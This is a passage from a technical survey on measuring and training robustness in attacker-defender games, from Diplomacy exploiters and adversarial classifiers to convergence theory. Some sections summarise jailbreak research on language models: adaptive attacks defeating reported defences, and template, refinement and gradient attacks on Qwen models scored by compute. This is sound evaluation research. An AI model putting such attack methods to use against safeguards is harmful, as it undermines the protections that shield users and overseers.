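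The choice of exploiter can change which defender looks safest. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. They tested each agent by playing one exploiter against six copies of it. The exploiter sampled a few sets of moves that the copies might make, then chose the move with the highest predicted value against those samples. Because a seven-player game has no single value to compare with, exploitability here means the margin by which the exploiter beats the copies.

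They used two versions. The "few-shot" exploiter took its candidate moves from a network that imitates human players and its predictions from an unrelated training run. The strongest exploiter they found also considered moves suggested by the agent under attack, and used that agent's own predictions. With four sampled sets of moves, the estimates were:

| How the agent trained | Few-shot exploiter | Strongest exploiter found |
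|---|---|---|
| Against its latest version | 0.129 | 0.341 |
| Against past play, first method | 0.262 | 0.364 |
| Against past play, second method | 0.140 | 0.411 |

The agent in the last row is about half as exploitable as the one above it by the few-shot estimate, but more exploitable by the stronger exploiter's estimate. The stronger exploiter's estimate for that agent was also still rising, from 0.223 with one sample to 0.338 with two and 0.411 with four. During training, few-shot exploitability fell while the strongest exploit hardly changed, so the stronger test did not confirm the apparent progress.

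Some few-shot estimates of exploitability were negative. True exploitability cannot be negative in this setting, because an exploiter could break even by copying the agent it is attacking. A negative estimate is therefore a clear sign of a weak exploiter, but a small positive estimate might also come from one.

Language-model defences have failed in this way on a larger scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 recent defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They designed each attack around the specific defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by first testing the exploiter on a defender with a known weakness, and by checking whether the exploiter's success is still rising when training stops, but the result is still a lower bound.

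### Retraining the defender

The best-response gap requires the opposite test, in which the attacker stays fixed and a new defender tries to do better. For a language model, the procedure would be:

1. Freeze the attacker and collect a large set of its prompts, keeping some aside for scoring. If conversations last several turns, let the frozen attacker play live, because its later prompts depend on the answers.
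2. Record the current defender's average score on the prompts set aside.
3. Train several fresh defenders of the same size against the frozen attacker, from different random starting points. Train some of them for longer than the original.
4. Repeat with a larger defender.
5. Choose the best new defender using a separate set of prompts, score it on the prompts from step 2, and subtract the original defender's score.

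If the new defender is $d'$, the result is again a lower bound:

$$\text{gap}(d,a)\;\ge\;u(d',a)-u(d,a)$$

If a better defender exists that training failed to find, the true gap is larger than the measured one. An improvement of zero could mean that the original defender was already an exact best response, or that every run got stuck at the same local optimum.

Unlike exploitability, the best-response gap often has a useful upper bound as well as a lower one, because no defender can score more than the maximum reward. In MAGIC, the system of Wen and colleagues, the best answer to any prompt earns 1.5. Suppose a defender averages 1.3 against the frozen attacker, and retraining at the same size raises this to 1.4. The gap is then between 0.1 and 0.2. If some prompts are too ambiguous for any defender to answer perfectly, the gap is less than 0.2.

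If a larger defender averages 1.48, the extra 0.08 might come from policies that the smaller network cannot express, or the larger network might be easier to train. The gap is then at least 0.18 relative to the larger policy class, but the proven gap within the original class is still 0.1.

### Playing every checkpoint against every other

Both tests look at one moment in training. To see how the players change, researchers save copies, called checkpoints, and play every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint. Suppose the two players in the earlier filter game take turns to switch to an exact best response. The attacker starts with attack 1, the defender answers with filter 1, the attacker moves to attack 2, and so on. After three rounds the defender's payoffs are:

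| | Attacker 1 (attack 1) | Attacker 2 (attack 2) | Attacker 3 (attack 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (filter 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Defender 2 (filter 2) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Defender 3 (filter 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The diagonal shows each defender's score against the attacker it trained on. These scores are all zero, so a training log of only these scores would look perfect. Just to the right of the diagonal, each defender faces the next attacker and loses every time. Below the diagonal, defender 2 loses to attacker 1, which defender 1 had stopped, an example of forgetting. The first and third rows are identical because training has cycled back to the first defence.

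Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before can make a cycle look like progress. In Colonel Blotto, which Anthony and colleagues used as a small test case, players divide coins among several fields, and whoever puts more coins on a field wins it. With ten coins and three fields, (5, 4, 1) beats (4, 3, 3) on two fields, (3, 5, 2) beats (5, 4, 1) on two, and (4, 3, 3) beats (3, 5, 2) on two. A table comparing every checkpoint with every other would reveal such a cycle.

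In Diplomacy, Anthony and colleagues played checkpoints against one another and found that nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. They also treated the choice of checkpoint as a game and calculated an approximate equilibrium, which consistently favoured the most recent version. In one run, however, checkpoint 4 beat its predecessors but lost to later checkpoints by more than those predecessors did, so it had improved in a way that left it easier to exploit.

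Even so, the strongest exploiters won 48% of their games against the final agents, whereas an equal player would win about 14% (one in seven). This could not have shown up in the tables because they include only opponents that training produced. A defender's worst score in its row is therefore also a lower bound on its weakness, and a dedicated exploiter may expose a much greater one.

### Separating strategy from training noise

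Scores can also change from round to round because of randomness in training rather than a change in strategy. Two attackers trained from different random starting points may perform very differently against the same defender. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, tested how much of the change in one adversarial game came from this noise.

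Quantum key distribution lets two parties create a secret key by exchanging quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals disturbs them, which raises the error rate. The parties normally abandon the key if the error rate reaches about 11%. In Bagunu's simulation, the attacker learns when to intercept and the defender learns where to set this limit, choosing between 8% and 12%. The players take turns training for 10,000 episodes while the other's strategy stays fixed. After each of the defender's turns, a new attacker trains against it, and the share of episodes in which the defender catches that attacker measures how exploitable the defender is.

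The detection rate did not settle over 20 rounds. Bagunu then ran two controls, one with five fresh attackers trained separately against the same frozen defender and one with five defenders trained separately against the same frozen attacker. If the players were mainly reacting to each other, the scores should vary much less when the opponent is frozen.

The table compares the two kinds of variation. The attacker columns give the standard deviation of the detection rate in percentage points. The swing between rounds is calculated from the last ten rounds. The defender columns give the share of decisions that differed, counting only situations in which the choice of limit could matter. Q-learning, SARSA and Double Q-learning are three standard reinforcement-learning methods, and channel noise is the error rate without an eavesdropper.

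| Method and channel noise | Attacker: between rounds | Attacker: same opponent | Defender: between rounds | Defender: same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1% | 15.8 | 38.6 | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Q-learning, 3% | 26.6 | 25.4 | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| SARSA, 3% | 17.5 | 8.3 | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Double Q-learning, 1% | 30.9 | 23.6 | 39.0% | 60.0% |
| Double Q-learning, 3% | 27.0 | 35.5 | 17.5% | 22.4% |

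In most rows, retraining against an unchanged opponent produced about as much variation as the game itself. Bagunu concludes that the players fluctuate at the scale of training noise. The SARSA row fits this conclusion less well, because the attackers varied only half as much when retrained against an unchanged defender. Five retrained attackers give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the difference may be due to chance.

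The order of the scores provides some evidence of strategy. At 3% noise, scores tended to swing back to the attacker after a round that favoured the defender. The correlation between successive rounds was between −0.27 and −0.33, whereas independent rounds would give about −0.05. At 1% noise, the correlations were consistent with chance.

The attacker control also shows the risk of relying on one exploiter. In the first row, the defender caught the five attackers 22.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 38.6 points. For five percentages, those figures are possible only if it caught one attacker more than 75% of the time and the other four less than 10% on average. An evaluator who had trained only the attacker that was usually caught would have judged the defender to be strong. Since exploitability depends on the strongest attacker, the best of several exploiters is more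 informative than their average.

The defender control is similar to the retraining test for the best-response gap, but it records changes in decisions instead of changes in payoffs. Two defenders can make different decisions in many situations and still earn the same payoff, so the percentages in the last two columns do not measure how far either defender was from a best response.

### Counting the attacker's effort

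Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those needed to run the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. For each query limit, they record the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation spent so far. They plot one against the other to get a risk-compute curve. A useful summary is the amount of computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

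They tested three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing up to ten queries for each. Template attacks insert the request into ready-made wording, refinement attacks use a second model to revise the prompt after each failure, and gradient attacks use the target's internal calculations to search for text that makes it comply. Each cell gives the final success rate, followed by the computation needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations:

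| Target model | Template | Refinement | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99%; 8.2 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; not reached |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 83%; 24.5 | 75%; 44.8 | 67%; 189.0 |

On the smallest model, all three attacks succeed equally often, but the gradient attack costs more than twice as much as the template attack. The extra safety training in the last row makes refinement attacks less successful and more expensive but makes the model more vulnerable to gradient attacks. Measuring only the success rate of one kind of attack would not show these differences.

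An attack can need more computation because the target model is larger, even if the model is no more resistant. The gradient attack needs 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and takes roughly 15 times as much computation to run per step, which accounts for most of the increase. Whether the computation needed for attack grows faster than that needed for defence as models get larger is a separate question.

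An attack that needs fewer resources may also exist, so the measured amount is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, but they found that gradient attacks prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded 15% of the time when reused against a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Their count also leaves out human effort. Templates appear to need few resources partly because somebody else has already invented them.

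## Do attacker and defender training converge?

An attacker and defender can cycle forever even when each move is an exact best response. In the two-filter game, players who alternate best responses return to their starting strategies every four moves. The attacker changes its attack, the defender changes its filter, and then each changes back. The defender closes its best-response gap each time it moves, but its exploitability stays at 0.5.

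Trained agents can lose old defences in a similar way. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Gleave and colleagues in which retraining an agent against one attacker protected it from that attacker but could weaken it against others. Fluctuating scores alone don't prove that training is cycling, though, since training noise explained most of the swings in Bagunu's quantum-key game.

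### Small steps can also circle

Neural networks don't jump to a best response. They take small gradient steps, and these can fail too. In the standard example, one player chooses a number $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)=xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players step at the same time with step size $\eta$, their new positions are

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x$$

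When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth, but a thousand steps of size 0.01 still increase the squared distance by about 10.5%. If the players take turns instead, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant and they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance.

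The two-filter game has the same structure. If the defender runs filter 1 with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and the attacker uses attack 1 with probability $\tfrac12+y$, the defender's payoff is $-\tfrac12+2xy$. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) attributes the cycling to sign changes in the players' variables. When one player's variable changes sign, the other player's best response reverses, and that other player has to relearn how to respond.

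The extragradient method makes this example converge with a small change to the update. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to its original position. This multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so 100 steps of size 0.1 shrink it to about 37% of its starting value. The method's general guarantee, which Martin and Sandholm credit to Golowich and colleagues, is for smooth convex-concave games, in which each player's problem has a single valley or peak, so it does not cover training a deep network.

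### Better responses, worse robustness

Balcan and colleagues prove that alternating best responses can fail in a simple classification problem. Each example has a label $y$, either −1 or 1, and features that are independent given the label. Feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. The attacker can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

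A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|>\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can cancel or reverse the difference between the two classes' averages. Many non-robust features together may still predict the label very well on unattacked data. The defender minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. The hinge loss penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it.

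Suppose a feature averages $\mu=0.01$ for class 1 and −0.01 for class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon=0.02$. If the defender gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the class 1 average to −0.01 and raises the class −1 average to 0.01. Both averages now have the wrong sign, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, which raises the class 1 average to 0.03. The feature now looks three times as informative as it is, so the defender makes the weight positive again.

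Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-robust feature's weight can never keep the same sign for two rounds in a row. The weights must therefore change each round by at least the size of the non-robust ones:

$$\lVert w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\rVert^2\;\ge\sum_{i\text{ non-robust}}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

Training can converge only if these weights shrink to zero. They don't when there is one robust feature of limited accuracy, enough non-robust features with averages below $\varepsilon/2$ and bounded variance, and a large enough $\lambda$.

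The game does have a Nash equilibrium. In it, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by only $\mu_i$, which makes the feature's average zero for both classes, and shifts the robust features by the full $\varepsilon$. The non-robust features then carry no useful signal, so the defender gives them zero weight. Once it does, shifting them differently would not change the loss, so the attacker has nothing to gain either. Every Nash equilibrium has this same classifier.

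Alternating best responses would not stay at this equilibrium even if they reached it. Under the attack formula that Balcan and colleagues use for adversarial training, the attacker does not change a feature with zero weight, because changing it would not increase the defender's loss. The defender then trains on the original feature, which is useful for prediction, and gives it weight again.

The defender can reach the robust classifier by taking the attacker's reply into account. For a linear classifier, the worst attack adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ inside the hinge loss, so the defender can minimise

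$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

In what Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, the defender accounts for how the attack will change with its weights, whereas an alternating defender treats the current attack as fixed. Putting weight on a non-robust feature then does at least as much harm as good on average, and Balcan and colleagues prove that optimal adversarial training gives every such feature zero weight.

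Both methods were tested on artificial data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unattacked data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both, so anyone who looked only at accuracy on unattacked data would have chosen the worse model.

In another experiment, linear classifiers learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones against an attacker that could change each pixel by about a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with optimal adversarial training.

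When the defender took one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, alternating training's accuracy under attack fell by 10%, and with three by almost 20%. Extra steps bring the defender closer to an exact best response to the current attack, so in this experiment a smaller best-response gap came with a less robust classifier. The result is for linear classifiers, and Balcan and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

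### What Danskin's theorem allows

Standard adversarial training of deep networks resembles the one-step version. It finds an attack on the current weights, takes one gradient step, and then finds a new attack. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this reduces the worst-case loss. Write that loss as

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

If $L$ varies smoothly with the weights $\theta$, the set of allowed attacks $S$ is closed and bounded, and a single attack $\delta^*$ is the worst, then

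$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The defender can therefore treat the attack as fixed when calculating the gradient. The worst attack will change as the weights change, but for a very small step that change makes almost no difference to the loss. This justifies only a small step, not full retraining against the old attack, which is what an alternating best response does.

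The theorem guarantees less when several attacks are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any one of these worst attacks reduces the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that Latorre and colleagues showed such a step can increase that loss.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two possible attacks that cause losses of $2a+b$ and $-a+b$. At $a=b=0$, both losses are 0. The gradient for the first attack is $(2,1)$, and a step of size $\eta$ against it moves the weights to $(-2\eta,-\eta)$. The loss from the first attack falls to $-5\eta$, but the loss from the second rises to $\eta$, so the worst-case loss increases. Reducing only $b$ would have lowered both losses. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses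 several of the worst attacks to choose each step.

Ties are less of a problem if the loss is convex in the weights, though the losses of deep networks aren't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the convex version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. With a convex loss, the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient, a kind of slope that also exists at corners. A single subgradient step can still raise the loss, but a long series of shrinking steps approaches the minimum under standard conditions.

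A more basic problem is that the search for an attack on a deep network may miss the worst one. For that case, Mądry and colleagues claim only that if the attack found is the worst within some smaller set, the step reduces the worst-case loss over that set. That reduction may be worth little, since in the two-filter game a defender that trained only against attack 1 became more exploitable.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that substantially suboptimal attacks can send the defender's updates in a misleading direction, and adds that people usually stop the attacker's search early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but reports that the resulting networks are fairly robust to the kind of perturbation they were trained on. The case for adversarial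 training of deep networks is therefore mostly experimental.

### Responding to the opponent's whole history

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of its opponent's past choices. Suppose the players in the two-filter game start with filter 1 and attack 1, move at the same time, and keep their current choice when two options are equally good. The defender runs filter 1 for 3 rounds, filter 2 for 10, filter 1 for 18, filter 2 for 26 and filter 1 for 34. After 100 rounds it has used filter 1 55 times and filter 2 45 times. A defender that draws a filter at random from this history has an exploitability of 0.05, but the filter running in any given round still has an exploitability of 0.5.

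In fictitious play, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if the best responses are exact. But Martin and Sandholm describe a non-zero-sum two-player game by Lloyd Shapley in which fictitious play cycles forever, with each phase lasting longer than the one before. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to language-model training in which the attacker's and defender's rewards don't sum to zero.

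With neural networks, a player can respond to the average opponent by training against saved checkpoints chosen at random. DeepMind's AlphaStar project, which trained agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate version called league training. As Martin and Sandholm describe it, the main agents trained more often against past opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents trained only to exploit the current main agents, or to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The developers reset these exploiters from time to time to keep their strategies varied.

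### Building up a list of strategies

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses how to weight past strategies instead of counting them equally. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the players can use only these lists. The result is usually a random mixture for each player.
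3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all strategies in the full game.
4. Add any response that does better to the list and repeat. If neither player can do better, stop.

If the lists start with only filter 1 and attack 1, the attacker adds attack 2, and the defender then adds filter 2. In the equilibrium of the smaller game, both players now mix evenly between their two options. Neither can improve on this, so the algorithm stops with an exploitability of zero.

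The algorithm always finishes in a finite game, because every round except the last adds a new strategy from a finite set, but in the worst case it has to add them all. Step 3 also needs an exact best response, because if the search misses an improvement, the algorithm can stop too early with an exploitable mixture. Later researchers extended the method to continuous games. Martin and Sandholm quote one paper on this extension as saying that it converges fast when the strategy spaces have few dimensions, but a language model's strategy space has billions.

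Policy-space response oracles, from Lanctot and colleagues, adapt the double oracle algorithm to neural networks. Reinforcement learning trains a new network as an approximate best response, and that network joins the list. The method then plays every network on one list against every network on the other and uses the scores to choose the next mixture. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues note that such methods have worked well in experiments but are not guaranteed to get close to equilibrium within a known time. They also require a lot of computation because each round trains a new network.

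### Letting the attacker learn faster

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues avoid cycling by making the defender learn slowly. In their first algorithm, the attacker computes an exact best response in each round, and the defender then takes one gradient step. In the two-filter game, a defender that runs filter 1 too often always faces attack 2, so it shifts steadily towards filter 2. Once it reaches an even mix, it stays within one step of it.

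Computing a full best response for every defender step is slow. In the second algorithm, both players take gradient steps, but the attacker's are much larger, so the attacker stays close to a best response while the defender changes gradually.

They prove that both algorithms work in games where another agent in the defender's environment is partly or fully under the attacker's control. After enough rounds $T$, the defenders $d_1,\dots,d_T$ satisfy

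$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{exploitability}(d_t)\le\delta$$

for any chosen tolerance $\delta$. With an exact attacker, the required number of rounds grows as $1/\delta^2$, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds. For the second algorithm, the proof sets the attacker's step size in proportion to $\delta^4$ and the defender's in proportion to $\delta^8$. The number of rounds then grows as $1/\delta^{10}$, and halving the tolerance takes 1,024 times as many. These figures are upper limits, and training may be much faster in practice.

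The proof has conditions that neural networks don't meet. Each policy must be a table with a separate probability for every action in every situation. The starting positions must also adequately cover the situations that matter under best-response play. Under these conditions, if no small change to a player's table would improve its payoff, no large change would either. A neural network shares its weights across many situations and can get stuck at a local optimum.

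In rock-paper-scissors, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that neither gradient steps nor best responses reached low exploitability, whether the players updated simultaneously or in turn. Pairing an exact best-response attacker with a slowly updated defender brought exploitability close to zero. In Kuhn poker, a very small card game, the same pairing learned fastest and produced the least exploitable defender. Replacing the exact attacker with a sufficiently fast gradient-trained one worked almost as well.

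The experiments also included simulated sumo-wrestling robots, for which no exact best response is available. New attackers won less against the two-speed defender than against defenders trained at a single speed, by self-play or by fictitious play. This result is encouraging for two-speed training with neural networks, although a stronger attacker might change the ranking.

### Minimising exploitability directly

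A defender and attacker can also train to reduce NashConv, the sum of what each could gain by switching strategy alone. For $f(x,y)=xy$ with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, NashConv is $|x|+|y|$, and gradient descent on it leads to the equilibrium without circling. But calculating NashConv requires an exact best response for each player at every step.

Martin and Sandholm replace the exact responses with learned ones in two ways. In the first, a neural network takes the players' current strategies as input and outputs a best response for each player. It can store different responses to different strategies, so it doesn't have to relearn from scratch when a player's strategy changes sign. In the second, each player has ten candidate responses, and the one that currently works best guides the update. All ten keep learning, with more weight on the better ones, because otherwise the same candidate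 might be selected every time and the rest would stay untrained.

They offer no general proof of convergence, but they do give sufficient conditions. Exploitability, which they define as NashConv, must be convex in the quantities being trained. This holds for the probabilities in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. The step sizes $\nu_t$ and the errors $\varepsilon_t$ in the learned best responses must also satisfy

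$$\sum_t\nu_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\nu_t^2<\infty,\qquad\sum_t\nu_t\varepsilon_t<\infty$$

and the slopes must not grow too fast. With step sizes of $1/t$, a constant error breaks the third condition, however small it is. An error that shrinks as $1/t$ satisfies it. The learned attacker therefore has to keep improving throughout training.

In experiments, both methods converged on Shapley's game and on a three-player coin-matching game, while all the other gradient methods tested diverged. The proof does not cover these results, because the players' probabilities were calculated from the trained numbers with a nonlinear formula, which generally destroys the convexity that the proof requires. The method may be hard to scale, because if the defender is a neural network, the best-response network needs all of the defender's weights as input. Martin and Sandholm suggest giving it samples of the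 defender's behaviour instead, but leave this to future research.

### What the hardness results mean

No known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every such game. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis that when neither player's problem is convex, it is computationally hard in general to find even a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy slightly. The problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game that need not be zero-sum. Most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can solve either problem quickly in every case.

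The result applies to the hardest games in a very broad class, and a particular neural network's game may be much easier. The games studied by Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues are also non-convex for both players, but their structure allows a fast algorithm. The classification game studied by Balcan and colleagues is not convex-concave either, but minimising a single loss function solves it. Nobody has identified a similar structure that covers deep networks in general, so whether their training gets close to equilibrium has to be measured.

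Alternating best responses cycle even in the two-filter game, which takes one line of algebra to solve, so hardness doesn't explain cycling either. Finding a local equilibrium wouldn't be enough to make a defender safe, because an attacker might still succeed with a very different strategy.

### The average defender and the last one

Several of these guarantees apply to averages over training, but developers usually release a single model, often the last. The difference can be large. The table gives results for the two-filter game after 100 rounds, starting from filter 1. The average defender picks one of the 100 saved defenders at random each time it faces an attack. In the bottom row, the defender changes its probability of running filter 1 by 0.01 per round.

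| Training method | Exploitability of last defender | Exploitability of average defender |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exact attacker, slow defender | At most 0.01 | 0.12 |

In the top row, the average defender is perfect even though every saved defender is poor. In the bottom row, the last defender is better than the average defender, because the average still includes early versions that ran filter 1 most of the time.

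The same difference appears in $f(x,y)=xy$. If the players start at $(1,0)$ and take 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1, they finish 1.64 from the equilibrium, but their average position is only 0.26 from it. Balcan and colleagues cite a more general result by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, who showed that a widely studied family of learning rules can cycle even though the players' average results provably approach equilibrium.

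The guarantee of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues is more useful for choosing one model, because it limits the average exploitability of the individual defenders rather than the exploitability of their mixture. If that average is at most 0.01, no more than a tenth of the saved defenders can have an exploitability above 0.1, but the last defender could be one of them. They say that adding a regularisation term, which discourages extreme policies, would extend the guarantee to the last defender. DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego by self-play, also uses regularisation to stop the players' strategies from cycling.

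A developer could release the average defender by keeping many checkpoints and choosing one at random for each request. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would not produce the same defender, because a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. The random choice has to stay hidden from the attacker, as it did with the two filters.

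## Can the defender's policy class contain the best response?

A defender may play badly because its policy class lacks a good response, or because training has not found one that the class contains. Let $D$ be the defender's class and $D^+$ a larger class that includes it. Against a fixed attacker $a$, the defender's distance from the best policy in $D^+$ has two parts:

$$\max_{d'\in D^+}u(d',a)-u(d,a)=\underbrace{\max_{d'\in D^+}u(d',a)-\max_{d'\in D}u(d',a)}_{\text{missing from the class}}+\underbrace{\max_{d'\in D}u(d',a)-u(d,a)}_{\text{not yet found}}$$

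Longer training can reduce the part labelled "not yet found", which is the best-response gap. However long training lasts, reducing the part missing from the class requires a larger network, a different architecture or looser constraints.

A larger class, such as one that adds randomised policies, can also raise the value of the game without improving the response to any single attacker. Against a fixed attacker, a randomised defender earns the average of what the policies it draws from would earn, and at least one of those policies does as well as the average. Randomising therefore never reduces the best-response gap. But it can raise the payoff the defender can guarantee, which goes from −1 to −0.5 in the two-filter game.

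### Mixing two classifiers

Pinot and colleagues prove that a mixture of two classifiers can improve on any deterministic one when the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each point it moves. They start with a classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best response to that attack. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. An attack that fools $h_1$ now succeeds with probability $\alpha$ instead of every time. The proof requires $\alpha$ to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so an attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with a probability below $\lambda$, which is too low to offset the penalty.

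The paper illustrates the idea with a drawing in which an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. An even mixture of the two classifiers leaves 2 attacks that always work, 6 old ones that work half the time and 3 new ones that work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

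In experiments, an adversarially trained network handled 80% of the images, and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, handled the rest. On CIFAR-10, the mixture of the two networks labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The mixture did slightly worse on unattacked images, labelling 80% correctly compared with the single network's 83%.

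The attack on the mixture appears to have been too weak. Suppose the mixture's first network is as robust as the single network in the comparison. An attacker could then ignore the second network and reduce the first network's accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network made no mistakes, the mixture's accuracy would be at most $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%$, which is below the reported 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later work found existing randomised ensembles more vulnerable than their developers had claimed.

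Pinot and colleagues left open whether the fully randomised game has an equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that it does, provided some randomised defender attains the lowest possible worst-case loss rather than only approaching it. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a weighted mixture of networks to find such an equilibrium. In each round, every network takes a gradient step on attacked images, and networks with lower losses gain weight. The attacker uses gradient steps with added random noise. An idealised, continuous-time version of this algorithm converges to an equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after time $T$. The practical version uses a fixed number of networks and discrete steps, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

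### When randomising does not help

A mixture only helps if its members fail on different attacks. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula:

$$\text{error of the mixture}=\text{average error of its members}-\text{average matching penny gap}$$

Both errors are error rates under attack. For each example, the matching penny gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool by attacking each member separately, minus the largest share it can fool with a single change. In the two-filter game, the attacker can beat either filter, but a single attack beats only half of an even mixture, so the gap is 0.5.

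A mixture beats the best single classifier in the class only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best classifier's error. Suppose two classifiers have errors of 30% and 40%, and the first is the best in the class. In an even mixture, the members' average error is 35%, so the mixture beats the first classifier only if the average gap exceeds 5 percentage points.

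Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an extreme example with one data point and infinitely many linear classifiers. The attacker can fool each classifier with exactly one change, which is different for every classifier. Each classifier alone has an error of 100%, but if the defender draws one at random from the continuous range, the attacker's chance of guessing the right change is zero. By contrast, in a family of classifiers with parallel boundaries, an attacker that can fool two of them separately can fool both with the same change, so a mixture is never better than its best member.

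With only two labels, a deterministic classifier can always match a randomised one if the class is rich enough. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier gives label 1 to input $x$. Each cut-off between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that gives label 1 when $h(x)$ exceeds the cut-off. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the average error of these classifiers, over all cut-offs, is no higher than the error of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them performs at least as well.

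In the earlier example of Meunier and colleagues, with half the points at 0 and the rest at −1 and 1, flipping a coin between two simple classifiers gave an error of three quarters. A deterministic rule can combine the two by giving a point the label of the points at 0 whenever either classifier does. This rule gets all the points at 0 right, which limits its error to one half. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every point to 0. The coin flip helped only because the original class of classifiers did not contain this combined rule.

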